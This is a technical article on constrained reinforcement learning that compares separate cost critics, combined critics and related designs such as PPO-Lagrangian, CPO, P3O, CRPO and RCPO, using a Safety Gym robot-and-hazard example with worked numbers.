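# Separate cost critics and single-network designs in constrained reinforcement learning: safety, stability and computing cost

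## The constrained problem and the places where safety can enter the learner

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome. It gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Typical applications are robots that work near people, underwater vehicles with limited power, and electricity grid controllers.

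The designer of a constrained agent can train an extra neural network to predict the safety cost, or fold the cost into the components that already handle the reward. The extra network takes memory and computing time, while folding the cost in changes what the remaining network has to learn and can make training unstable. There is no standard choice. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven popular methods on a set of simulated robot tasks and found that none was consistently best.

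### A robot, a hazard and a budget

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, and one of its tasks will serve as the example throughout. A small robot drives around a flat floor towards a goal. It earns reward for getting closer and for arriving, after which the goal moves to a new location. Circular hazard zones are marked on the floor. Every step inside a zone has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Each episode, or attempt, lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The zones don't physically block the robot, and driving straight across one is often the quickest way to the goal.

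The budget limits an average, so a robot with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode can meet it by taking 100 in every fourth episode and none in the other three. For designers who find this unacceptable, Ray and colleagues mention other constraints, including a cap on the probability of a bad episode, a cap on the average cost of the worst episodes, and a separate limit for each state. Most work in the field still limits the expected total cost.

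The formal name for this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had engineering systems in mind, where a single controller minimises one quantity, such as delay, while keeping others within bounds. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the version that deep reinforcement learning uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained process adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem reads:

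maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions. J_r(π) is its average total reward, J_c(π) is its average total cost, and d is the budget. If there are finitely many states and the designer knows all the probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. The robot has infinitely many states and its designer doesn't know the probabilities, so the designer must learn from samples.

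A CMDP sets a budget of, say, 25 unsafe steps instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one, mainly because nobody can work out in advance which penalty would produce 25. Reductions below the budget also don't count in a CMDP, so a robot with 10 unsafe steps ranks no higher than one with 25 if both earn the same reward.

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* distinguishes the plain sum over an episode from the discounted sum, which multiplies whatever happens t steps ahead by γ^t, for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps ahead gets about 37% of its full weight. Practitioners often aim for the plain sum but use discounts in their value estimates. This mismatch is tolerable for reward, but for cost it changes what the budget means. A robot that spends 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode in hazards, evenly spread, has a plain total of 25 and a discounted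 total of about 2.5. If the code compared the discounted total with a budget of 25, the robot could spend a quarter of its steps in hazards and still meet the budget. Ray and colleagues constrain the plain sum. Tomilin and colleagues state the problem with discounts, then call a policy safe when its undiscounted episode cost stays below 25. Anyone who reuses a published budget should check which total it refers to.

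### Policies, critics and advantages

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The robot's policy turns sensor readings into a probability distribution over movements, and training makes movements that led to good results more probable.

Deciding what worked out well is the hard part. The simplest method, REINFORCE, plays out an episode, adds up the reward, and credits the total to the actions that came before it. This needs no second network, but the signal is very noisy because the total mixes luck with good choices. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to learn a value function as a baseline. The network that learns it is called the critic, and methods with both a policy and a critic are called actor-critic methods.

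A critic can predict either of two things. V(s) is the total to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the total to expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. One common way to train a critic is to move V(s) slightly towards the target r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. This target includes the critic's own prediction, so an error in one state can spread to others.

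Replacing the reward r with the cost c in the same method gives a cost critic, with V_c, Q_c and A_c. Only the interpretation changes, since a positive cost advantage means that an action is more dangerous than usual.

Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard, with the goal on the far side. It can cross the hazard or go around it, and its current policy crosses one time in three. The figures in this example are invented.

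| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Reward advantage | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the hazard | 12 | 8 | +2 | +4 |
| Go round | 9 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Average under the policy | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Crossing more often increases the robot's reward but also its cost, so something has to set how much cost counts relative to reward.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual exchange rate is a multiplier λ, which may not fall below zero. It turns the constrained problem into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

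L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The policy maximises L while λ minimises it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so no over-budget policy can be optimal. If the policy is under budget, the minimising λ is zero, and only the reward remains. Maximising L over policies under the worst λ is therefore equivalent to the original problem. The idea is as old as the framework. Routledge's contents list for Altman's book has a heading for the Lagrangian approach under each of discounted, average and total cost.

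In practice the two sides take turns. The learner improves the policy for a while at the current λ, measures the cost, and updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

with η a small step size. If η is 0.01 and the robot averages 60 unsafe steps, λ rises by 0.35. Once the average has dropped to 15, λ falls by 0.10 per update. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, and warns that the policy may break the constraint while the price is still adjusting. With several constraints, each has its own price.

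The multiplier λ enters the policy update through the combined advantage, A_r − λA_c. In the example, crossing scores 2 − 4λ and going round scores −1 + 2λ, so the robot learns to cross when λ is below 0.5 and to go round when it is above. The budget d does not appear in either score because, at a fixed λ, it only adds a constant to L. It influences the policy through the multiplier update.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

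Learners also differ in which data they use. An on-policy method updates only from data that the latest version of the policy collected, whereas an off-policy method can use data from any point in training (OpenAI, *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms*). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the most common on-policy method in this field, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy method.

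Ray and colleagues trained the robot for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. They discarded each of the roughly 333 batches after use. An off-policy learner would store the old steps in a memory and reuse them. This matters for safety as well as data efficiency because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a learner without such a memory must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

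The choice also affects the critics. PPO typically uses V(s) and estimates advantages from the fresh batch. SAC learns Q(s, a), which takes the action as an input, so a stored step remains useful even if the current policy would have acted differently. J_c is harder to measure off-policy. Averaging the costs in a fresh batch estimates J_c for the current policy, but a replay memory also contains costs from earlier policies, which distort the average.

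### Where the cost can enter

A design has to include the cost somewhere in the learner, and there are six main places to do it. Designs of all six kinds train a policy network.

| Design | Networks trained besides the policy | Where the cost acts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cost critic | A reward critic and a cost critic for each constraint | In the policy update, after value estimation |
| Combined critic | One critic, on reward minus λ times cost | In each step's reward, before value estimation |
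| Enlarged state | One critic, with the remaining budget as an extra input | In the observation, and in the reward once the budget is gone |
| Ending of episodes | One reward critic | In the moment at which reward stops |
| Shared-trunk critic | One network body with an output head for reward and one for each cost | In the policy update, after value estimation |
| Sampled costs | None, or a reward critic only | In the totals measured over whole episodes |

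PPO-Lagrangian, the standard baseline, has a separate cost critic. Methods that treat the multiplier differently can have one too, such as the constrained policy optimization of Achiam and colleagues, which computes a new penalty coefficient at every update. The simplest method with a combined critic is the baseline that Tomilin and colleagues call PPOCost, which is ordinary PPO with the cost counted as negative reward.

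Safety can also enter through an enlarged state. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-system control, includes Sauté PPO, which adds the unspent budget to the observation and then runs plain PPO. The robot would see "11 left" next to its distance readings and could drive more carefully as the number shrank, provided that running out also lowered its reward. A cruder method is to end the episode when the budget runs out. The software library OmniSafe includes a version of PPO for such early-terminated problems in its *On-Policy Algorithms*. If the episode stops at the 26th unsafe step, the robot loses the reward it could still have earned, and an ordinary reward critic learns to account for this without a cost signal.

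A shared-trunk critic predicts reward and cost separately but computes both from the same internal layers. A learner can instead use sampled costs without predicting them. It counts, say, 40 unsafe steps in an episode, multiplies that count by λ, subtracts the result from the episode's reward, and credits the remainder to the actions taken. This method is REINFORCE with a penalty, and it has the same noisy gradient estimates.

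### Three choices that one label hides

Descriptions of these methods tend not to distinguish between the number of networks, the point at which reward and cost are added, and the way λ is set. The names can also be confusing. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes Lagrangian actor-critic methods as often having one critic for reward and one for cost, and reports that this scheme is also called reward shaping, a name that would suggest to most readers a single critic on a modified reward.

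The number of networks in a design is a limited guide to how it handles cost. In this field, a single-network design enforces the constraint without a separate network for cost. The count excludes the policy. A shared-trunk critic therefore qualifies, even though its cost prediction is as distinct as a separate critic's.

PPO-Lagrangian uses two critics to estimate reward and safety separately, but it combines the estimates when it updates the policy. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the usual arrangement. Separate value functions for reward and power use produce separate advantages, which are then combined into a single Lagrangian advantage for the policy. Off-policy methods do the same with Q-values. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), the policy of the Lagrangian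 SAC baseline maximises Q − λ(Q_C − δ) plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness, where δ is a safety threshold.

With exact critics, a fixed λ and a common discount factor, adding late and adding early give the same answer, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values:

V_{r−λc}(s) = V_r(s) − λV_c(s)

The same holds for Q and for the advantage. For the robot at λ = 1, a combined critic gives crossing a value of 12 − 8 = 4 and going round a value of 9 − 2 = 7. The average under the present policy is 6, so the advantages are −2 and +1. With two critics, subtracting the cost advantage from the reward advantage gives 2 − 4 = −2 for crossing and −1 + 2 = +1 for going round, so the policy is updated with the same advantages in both designs.

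The equality no longer holds when the two estimates follow different rules. The safety critic in *Action Mapping* has its own discount factor, and its target uses the lowest-cost next action instead of the one the policy would take. A single critic trained on the summed signal cannot apply either rule to the cost alone.

A designer can fix λ by hand or let it adapt, with either one critic or two. The underwater-vehicle paper contrasts a fixed energy weight, which multiplies a rough proxy for effort, with a multiplier that rises and falls with measured power. A learner can also do without λ. Tomilin and colleagues include CRPO, which takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and a step to reduce cost otherwise, so it never adds the two signals.

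When λ adapts during training, it matters whether reward and cost are combined before or after the critics estimate them, even if the critics are perfect. If λ rises from 0.25 to 1 while the robot's policy stays the same, the separate critics' estimates of 10 for reward and 4 for cost remain correct. But the correct value for a combined critic, reward minus λ times cost, drops from 9 to 6, so the network has to relearn it.

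## Training on-policy with a separate cost critic

In each update of PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines Ray and colleagues ran on Safety Gym, the learner collects a batch of experience, estimates the reward and cost advantages, changes the policy and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier.

### From a batch of steps to two advantages

The robot drives with its current policy until the batch is full, while the learner stores the state, action, reward and cost of every step. Each critic then learns by regression. The reward critic V_r(s) is fitted to the discounted reward that followed state s, and the cost critic V_c(s) to the discounted cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) minimises the squared error of both predictions. The targets can be sampled totals, or totals whose later part comes from the critic's own prediction. Some programs compute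 the advantages with the critics from the previous update before fitting the critics to the new batch.

For a single step, the estimated cost advantage is:

δ_c = c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

Suppose V_c is 4 at the edge of the hazard. If the robot crosses, it incurs a cost of 1 and reaches a state where V_c is 7. With γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the cost advantage of crossing is 1 + 7 − 4 = +4. If the robot goes round, it incurs no cost and reaches a state where V_c is 2, so the cost advantage is 0 + 2 − 4 = −2. The same calculation with rewards and V_r gives reward advantages of +2 for crossing and −1 for going round.

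This estimate depends heavily on V_c(s′) being right. Adding up all the later costs instead avoids that dependence but brings in a lot of luck. The standard compromise is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the later one-step errors with shrinking weights:

A_c = δ_c(t) + (γw)δ_c(t+1) + (γw)²δ_c(t+2) + …

With w = 0, the sum includes only the first error, and with w = 1 it equals the sampled discounted cost minus V_c(s). In code, this weight often appears as "lam", but it is unrelated to the multiplier λ. *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for the constrained-learning library Safe Policy Optimization, lists one such weight for reward and another for cost. Both default to 0.95, but the designer can change them separately.

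### One policy update with numbers

The learner now combines the two advantages:

A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose λ is 0.8 and the policy crosses the hazard one time in three.

| Action | Probability | A_r | A_c | A_r − 0.8A_c | Divided by 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the hazard | 0.33 | +2 | +4 | −1.2 | −0.67 |
| Go round | 0.67 | −1 | −2 | +0.6 | +0.33 |

PPO takes several passes over the batch and maximises the average of

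min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. Samples of crossing lower its probability until ρ reaches 0.8, which takes it from 0.33 to 0.27. Samples of going round raise that action's probability until ρ reaches 1.2, which takes it from 0.67 to 0.80. Beyond those points the samples have no gradient. If the passes continue long enough, the robot will cross between 20% and 27% of the time.

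Finally, the learner averages the cost of the episodes in the batch. If the average is 40, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 to 0.95. With the same advantages, crossing would score (2 − 3.8)/1.95 = −0.92 in the next update.

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which action scores higher. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses the division to keep a large λ from changing the policy's parameters too much. At λ = 20, crossing has an unscaled score of −78, which is 65 times its score at λ = 0.8, but a scaled score of only −3.7. The scaled score gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. PPO's clipping can't replace the division, because it removes the gradient only after a sample's ratio has left the permitted range, and a single oversized step can take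 the ratio far outside that range.

Some learners, including the one in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), omit the division. The division has no effect if the program standardises the combined advantage afterwards, because rescaling to unit variance cancels any constant factor.

Implementations differ on when λ changes. Stooke and colleagues update it before the policy step, while *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates it afterwards. *PPO-EAL* (2026), which adds a further penalty term to the Lagrangian, updates λ once per batch rather than during the passes over it, to make convergence smoother. The multi-agent version in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) resets its multipliers to zero at the start of every update and adjusts them during the passes.

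### The multiplier needs no critic

The cost critic uses the recorded costs to attribute cost to particular actions. The multiplier, which sets how strongly those attributions count, uses the same records but usually depends only on episode totals. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard measure of J_c, which is the mean total cost of the completed episodes. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, takes the mean over the past few episodes, and neither calculation uses V_c.

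This separation makes some critic errors harmless. Suppose the cost critic underestimates every cost by half, so that crossing has a cost advantage of +2 instead of +4. The episodes still average 40 unsafe steps, so λ keeps rising, and once it has doubled, it makes up for the error. Attributing cost to the wrong action is more dangerous. If the critic attributes the cost of entering the hazard to an earlier turn, a higher λ only makes the robot avoid that turn more strongly.

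Even if a program subtracts the budget from each step's cost, the budget still affects the policy only through λ. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this subtraction and describes the resulting cost advantage as positive when the policy is over budget. But if the critic is trained on the same shifted costs and episodes have a fixed length, the shift cancels out of the advantage, which still averages zero.

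The multiplier also needs tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on two simple tasks, which kept the cost within budget but could substantially reduce the reward. Many programs update λ with the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Under a steady violation, λ then moves by about the learning rate at every update, whether the robot averages 30 unsafe steps or 60.

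### Constraining the policy step itself

PPO-Lagrangian reacts to a violation after it has happened. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, uses the cost advantage to predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise E[A_r] subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

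These averages use states from the current batch and actions from the new policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the current policy's. The policies within distance δ of the current one form the trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a later method in the same line of work, describes both averages as first-order approximations, which are reliable only near the current policy.

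Suppose the robot's discounted cost is 2.3, its discounted budget is 2.5 and γ is 0.99. A candidate policy would choose actions with an average cost advantage of 0.005. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives a predicted cost increase of 0.5. The candidate's predicted cost is therefore 2.8, so CPO rules it out, although the current policy is within budget.

To solve the problem for a neural network, CPO computes the gradient g of the reward term, the gradient b of the cost term and a matrix H that describes how the KL divergence curves. The new parameters are:

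θ_new = θ + (1/μ)H⁻¹(g − λb)

where μ is a multiplier for the trust region. CPO solves for μ and λ afresh at every update. It approximates the products with H⁻¹ to avoid inverting a huge matrix, then shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy the constraints.

Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step within the trust region can fix it. CPO then enters a recovery phase, in which it ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step that lowers the cost:

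θ_new = θ − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the constrained step exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ)γε_c/(1 − γ)², where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1,400 times ε_c. If ε_c is only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, but when each step's cost is 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. The bound shows why small steps help, but it is too loose to give the robot's designer a usable safety margin. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues created a margin by adding to the cost a learned model's predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

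CPO needs the reward gradient g and the cost gradient b separately to compute λ. A combined critic supplies only g − λb, for the λ used in its training signal, so CPO could not work with that critic alone. It could estimate b from raw sampled costs instead, but the estimate would be much noisier.

### A cheaper route to the same step

First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), from Zhang, Vuong and Ross, starts from the same constrained problem and avoids the matrix H. It first ignores the limits of the network and writes down the best policy in the trust region:

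π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp((A_r − λA_c)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the new policy favours high scores. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 1.5, the target probability of crossing is about 13%, down from 33%. FOCOPS then trains the network towards this target by ordinary gradient descent, and drops any state where the policy has already moved further than δ.

In theory, λ and τ both come from another optimisation problem, but Zhang, Vuong and Ross fix τ and update λ from sampled costs, as in PPO-Lagrangian, with an optional upper limit on λ. Because FOCOPS uses the advantages only in the combination A_r − λA_c, a combined critic could in principle supply them, but it would have to relearn its values whenever λ changed, as it would in PPO-Lagrangian.

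### A penalty that switches off

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) depends more directly on a separate cost estimate. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed or steadily growing penalty weight κ. The policy minimises:

L = L_r + κ max(0, L_c)

L_r is PPO's clipped reward loss. L_c applies the same clipping to the cost and adds the distance from the budget:

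L_c = E[max(ρA_c, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_c)] + (1 − γ)(J_c − d)

Ignoring the clipping, L_c for the candidate policy above is 0.005 + 0.01 × (2.3 − 2.5) = 0.003. This is positive, so the penalty applies. The penalty becomes active when the predicted cost exceeds the budget, which can happen while the measured cost is still below it. *CSPO* (2026) describes this less exactly, saying the penalty is active only when the policy violates the constraint.

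Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one for any finite κ at least as large as the best multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and a very large κ increases the error that comes from using the old policy's states. Their algorithm therefore multiplies κ by a constant factor until it reaches a maximum. They also found that a fixed κ works across tasks if the advantages are standardised. An implementer who does this should divide the budget term by the same number used to scale the cost advantage, or the penalty will switch on at the wrong cost.

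P3O needs a separate cost estimate because its penalty depends on whether the cost term alone is positive, and a combined critic gives only a single total for reward minus cost. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also needs one because it keeps the clipped cost term, but it changes where the penalty begins so that the policy approaches the budget more gradually.

### Switching between reward and cost

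Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, build a tolerance into the switching rule of constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO):

if J_c ≤ d + tolerance, take a step that raises J_r; otherwise, take a step that lowers J_c

If the robot averages 40 unsafe steps, the update uses −A_c alone. Crossing scores −4 and going round scores +2, whatever their rewards. Once the average falls below the threshold, the update uses A_r alone, and crossing scores +2 again. The average therefore tends to rise and fall near the robot's budget. Xu and colleagues regard the immediate switch as an advantage over multipliers, because a multiplier can take many updates to return to zero after the policy has become safe.

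The original version of CRPO also checks the budget differently from PPO-Lagrangian. It averages the estimated Q_c values of starting states and actions, so an error in the cost critic can trigger the wrong kind of step. An implementation can use sampled episode costs for this check instead. During a cost step, it would still need a cost advantage, or a noisier sampled substitute, to identify which actions to discourage, because a combined critic does not identify them.

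Xu and colleagues prove that with natural policy gradient, a relative of CPO's trust-region step, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. They suggest PPO as another option for the individual steps, but the proof does not cover it.

### Making the multiplier respond faster

Stooke and colleagues keep the multiplier λ but change how it is updated. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, which is called integral control. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost too low, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. They observed such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

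Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Δ is the present excess J_c − d, and I is the running sum of past excesses, which may not fall below zero. D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Suppose K_I is 0.01, K_P and K_D are 0.02, and I stands at 80. The cost rises from 35 to 40, and the budget is 25. I becomes 95 and contributes 0.95, the same as λ in the ordinary update above. The proportional term adds 0.30 and the derivative term adds 0.10, for a total of 1.35. When the cost returns to 25, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations in one experiment, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

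PID control computes all three of its terms from sampled episode costs, so it doesn't need a cost critic. But it changes λ quickly, so Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost. They also propose multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that the two always have equal influence when λ = 1. This correction requires two separate gradients. With it, the learning curves barely changed when they scaled the rewards by 0.1 or 10.

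The label "PPO-Lagrangian" doesn't reveal which multiplier rule a program uses. In FSRL, another software library, the PPO-Lagrangian agent has a PID multiplier.

### Several constraints

With K constraints, the numerator of the combined advantage becomes:

A_r − λ_1A_1 − λ_2A_2 − … − λ_KA_K

Each multiplier is updated against its own budget, so the weights change independently. If the learner had a single critic for the total cost, it couldn't raise the weight on collisions without also raising the weight on energy use. The usual solution is a cost critic for each constraint, as in *PPO-EAL* and P3O. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* uses one for every cost of every agent, so three robots with two costs each would need six cost critics and one shared reward critic.

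CPO needs a separate gradient b for each constraint, and P3O needs a separate max(0, L_c) term for each. CRPO can choose any violated constraint for its next cost step, but it must estimate that constraint's cost separately. One critic is enough if several hazards share a single budget, because the designer can add their costs together before training. Stooke and colleagues do this, using one all-encompassing cost.

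### Thousands of robots and very short rollouts

All these methods need an estimate of J_c, which the learner could get in the earlier examples by averaging over complete episodes. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a single chip, with each robot taking only a few steps between policy updates. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) examines how this affects constrained learning. Its default setup runs 2,000 environments for 10 steps per update, for a batch of 20,000 steps. If all the robots start together, a 1,000-step episode finishes only once every 100 updates. The finished episode is also a poor measure of the current policy because it contains 10 steps from each of 100 successive policies.

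Lim and Yoo therefore stagger the episodes. At any moment, 100 groups of 20 robots are at different stages, so every batch covers the whole episode. They estimate the episode cost from these batches in two ways. The sampled-cost estimate adds up the 100 groups' average costs over their 10 steps. If every group averages 0.4, the estimated episode cost is 40. The critic-value estimate averages V_c over all the states in the batch and compares the result with a budget in the critic's own discounted units. CPO trains a cost critic in both cases, because it needs A_c for the policy step, so the comparison is only between ways of measuring J_c.

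Lim and Yoo tested both estimates with CPO on two Safety Gym-style tasks with a cost limit of 25. With 2,000 synchronised robots and the cost of the last completed episode as the estimate, final costs were 55 for a simple point robot and 66 for a car. With staggering, the sampled-cost estimate reduced them to 26–29 across all settings, and the critic-value estimate to 28–30. All of these costs were still over the limit. They then tightened the constraint by adding a safety margin to the estimate. The table gives the average final reward and cost over eight training runs with this margin.

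| Robot | Environments | Sampled cost: reward | Sampled cost: cost | Critic value: reward | Critic value: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 24.5 |
| Point | 4,000 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.4 | 24.6 |
| Point | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 26.9 |
| Car | 2,000 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Car | 4,000 | 24.4 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Car | 8,000 | 29.6 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 26.4 |

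The sampled-cost estimate kept the average cost below the limit of 25 in all six settings. With the critic-value estimate, the average cost exceeded the limit in three of them, and part of the higher reward there came from breaking the constraint. But with 2,000 environments, the critic-value estimate earned more reward within the limit on both tasks, because the sampled-cost version left almost half the budget unused. The margin depends on the number of samples, so less of the budget goes unused as the batch grows. In a further test with 32,000 point robots, both estimates met the limit, with costs of 23.1 and 24.9 and similar rewards.

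Lim and Yoo attribute the weaker cost control of the critic-value estimate to errors in the critic, which learns from short rollouts and its own predictions. Their margin covers sampling error but not these errors. It also uses two more learned models to correct for earlier policies having determined where each 10-step piece began. In their tests, this correction had little effect on its own.

Massively parallel training used data less efficiently than standard training on full episodes, generally earning less reward for the same number of environment steps. With 8,000 environments, however, it reached comparable reward in substantially less time and controlled the cost better. Lim and Yoo show this in learning curves and give no single speed-up factor. Increasing the number of environments from 2,000 to 8,000 quadrupled the data and multiplied the running time by 3.2 for the point robot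 and 3.9 for the car. For the point robot, a batch of 80,000 steps took about 20% less time with 8,000 environments running 10 steps each than with 2,000 running 40 steps each. For the car, it took only 2% less. At 8,000 environments, the safety margin, including its two extra models, added about 1% to the running time.

These experiments used CPO, CRPO and a Lagrangian method with trust-region steps, but not PPO. PPO-Lagrangian could use the sampled-cost estimate directly in its multiplier update, which needs only a current value of J_c.

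## Training one critic on reward minus a weighted cost

A learner with a combined critic, such as PPOCost, replaces the reward r at every step with r − λc, where c is the cost and λ is its weight, before it estimates any values. It then runs an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, with no changes to the critic, the advantage estimate or the policy update. For example, if the robot earns 0.3 for getting closer to the goal on a step inside a hazard, where the cost is 1, and λ is 0.5, the learner receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

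The program should still record the raw cost, because the combined total can't show whether the robot met its budget. At λ = 0.5, an episode with a reward of 40 and 20 unsafe steps has the same total as one with a reward of 30 and no unsafe steps.

Choosing the cost weight λ is still the hard part, and *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) describes it as a persistent difficulty of penalty methods.

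### Adapting the weight

Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) keeps the single critic but adjusts λ during training. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the critic towards the target

r − λc + γV(s′)

and use the result to update the policy. They update λ from sampled costs in the usual way. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest of all.

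A critic can't learn some constraints, such as a limit on the average torque over an episode. It can only learn a quantity that splits into the present step plus a discounted remainder, and an episode average doesn't split that way. RCPO therefore trains its critic on discounted step costs to guide the policy, and updates λ from the real constraint.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. For a robot with a torque limit, applying no torque is one such minimum. The proof doesn't establish how much reward the final policy earns. It also requires λ to change slowly enough for the critic to converge at each value, but in practice the critic lags behind, a problem known as target drift.

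In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used PPO and limited average torque to 25%. They compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the final reward, with average torque in brackets, for three of the five settings.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 (24.6%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
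| Hopper | 2,610.7 (31.5%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 1,138.5 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 1,151.8 (28.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | 1,547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313.1 (36.7%) | 1,012.2 (16.6%) | 1,031.5 (15.2%) |

A weight of 0.1 eliminated HalfCheetah's reward but reduced Ant's by less than a quarter, so a weight that suits one robot can be harmful for another. RCPO stayed under the limit on three robots and slightly exceeded it on the other three. It did badly on Walker2d, where plain PPO met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward. The experiment shows that a badly chosen weight does harm, but it included no fixed weights between 0.1 and 100, and a finer search might have found some as good as RCPO's.

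Tessler and colleagues also trained a simulated Mars rover to reach a goal without hitting rocks. RCPO learned faster and more steadily on this task than a version that used sampled totals instead of a critic. Neither experiment included a learner with two critics, so the paper has no evidence on how one critic compares with two.

Current software labelled RCPO may not use a single critic. OmniSafe lists RCPO among its second-order methods, alongside natural policy gradient, whereas Tessler and colleagues used first-order learners. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* describes the Lagrangian approach as lowering the reward after a violation, but OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code doesn't change the reward and instead combines two separate advantages. Its code for interior-point policy optimization, another penalty method, also takes two advantages. OmniSafe's RCPO therefore probably has a cost critic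 as well, and readers who want the single-critic version can check the code for a separate cost advantage.

### When one critic equals two

The equality between a combined critic and a pair of exact critics comes from splitting an expected discounted sum:

Q_{r−λc}(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t)]
= E[Σ γ^t r_t] − λE[Σ γ^t c_t]
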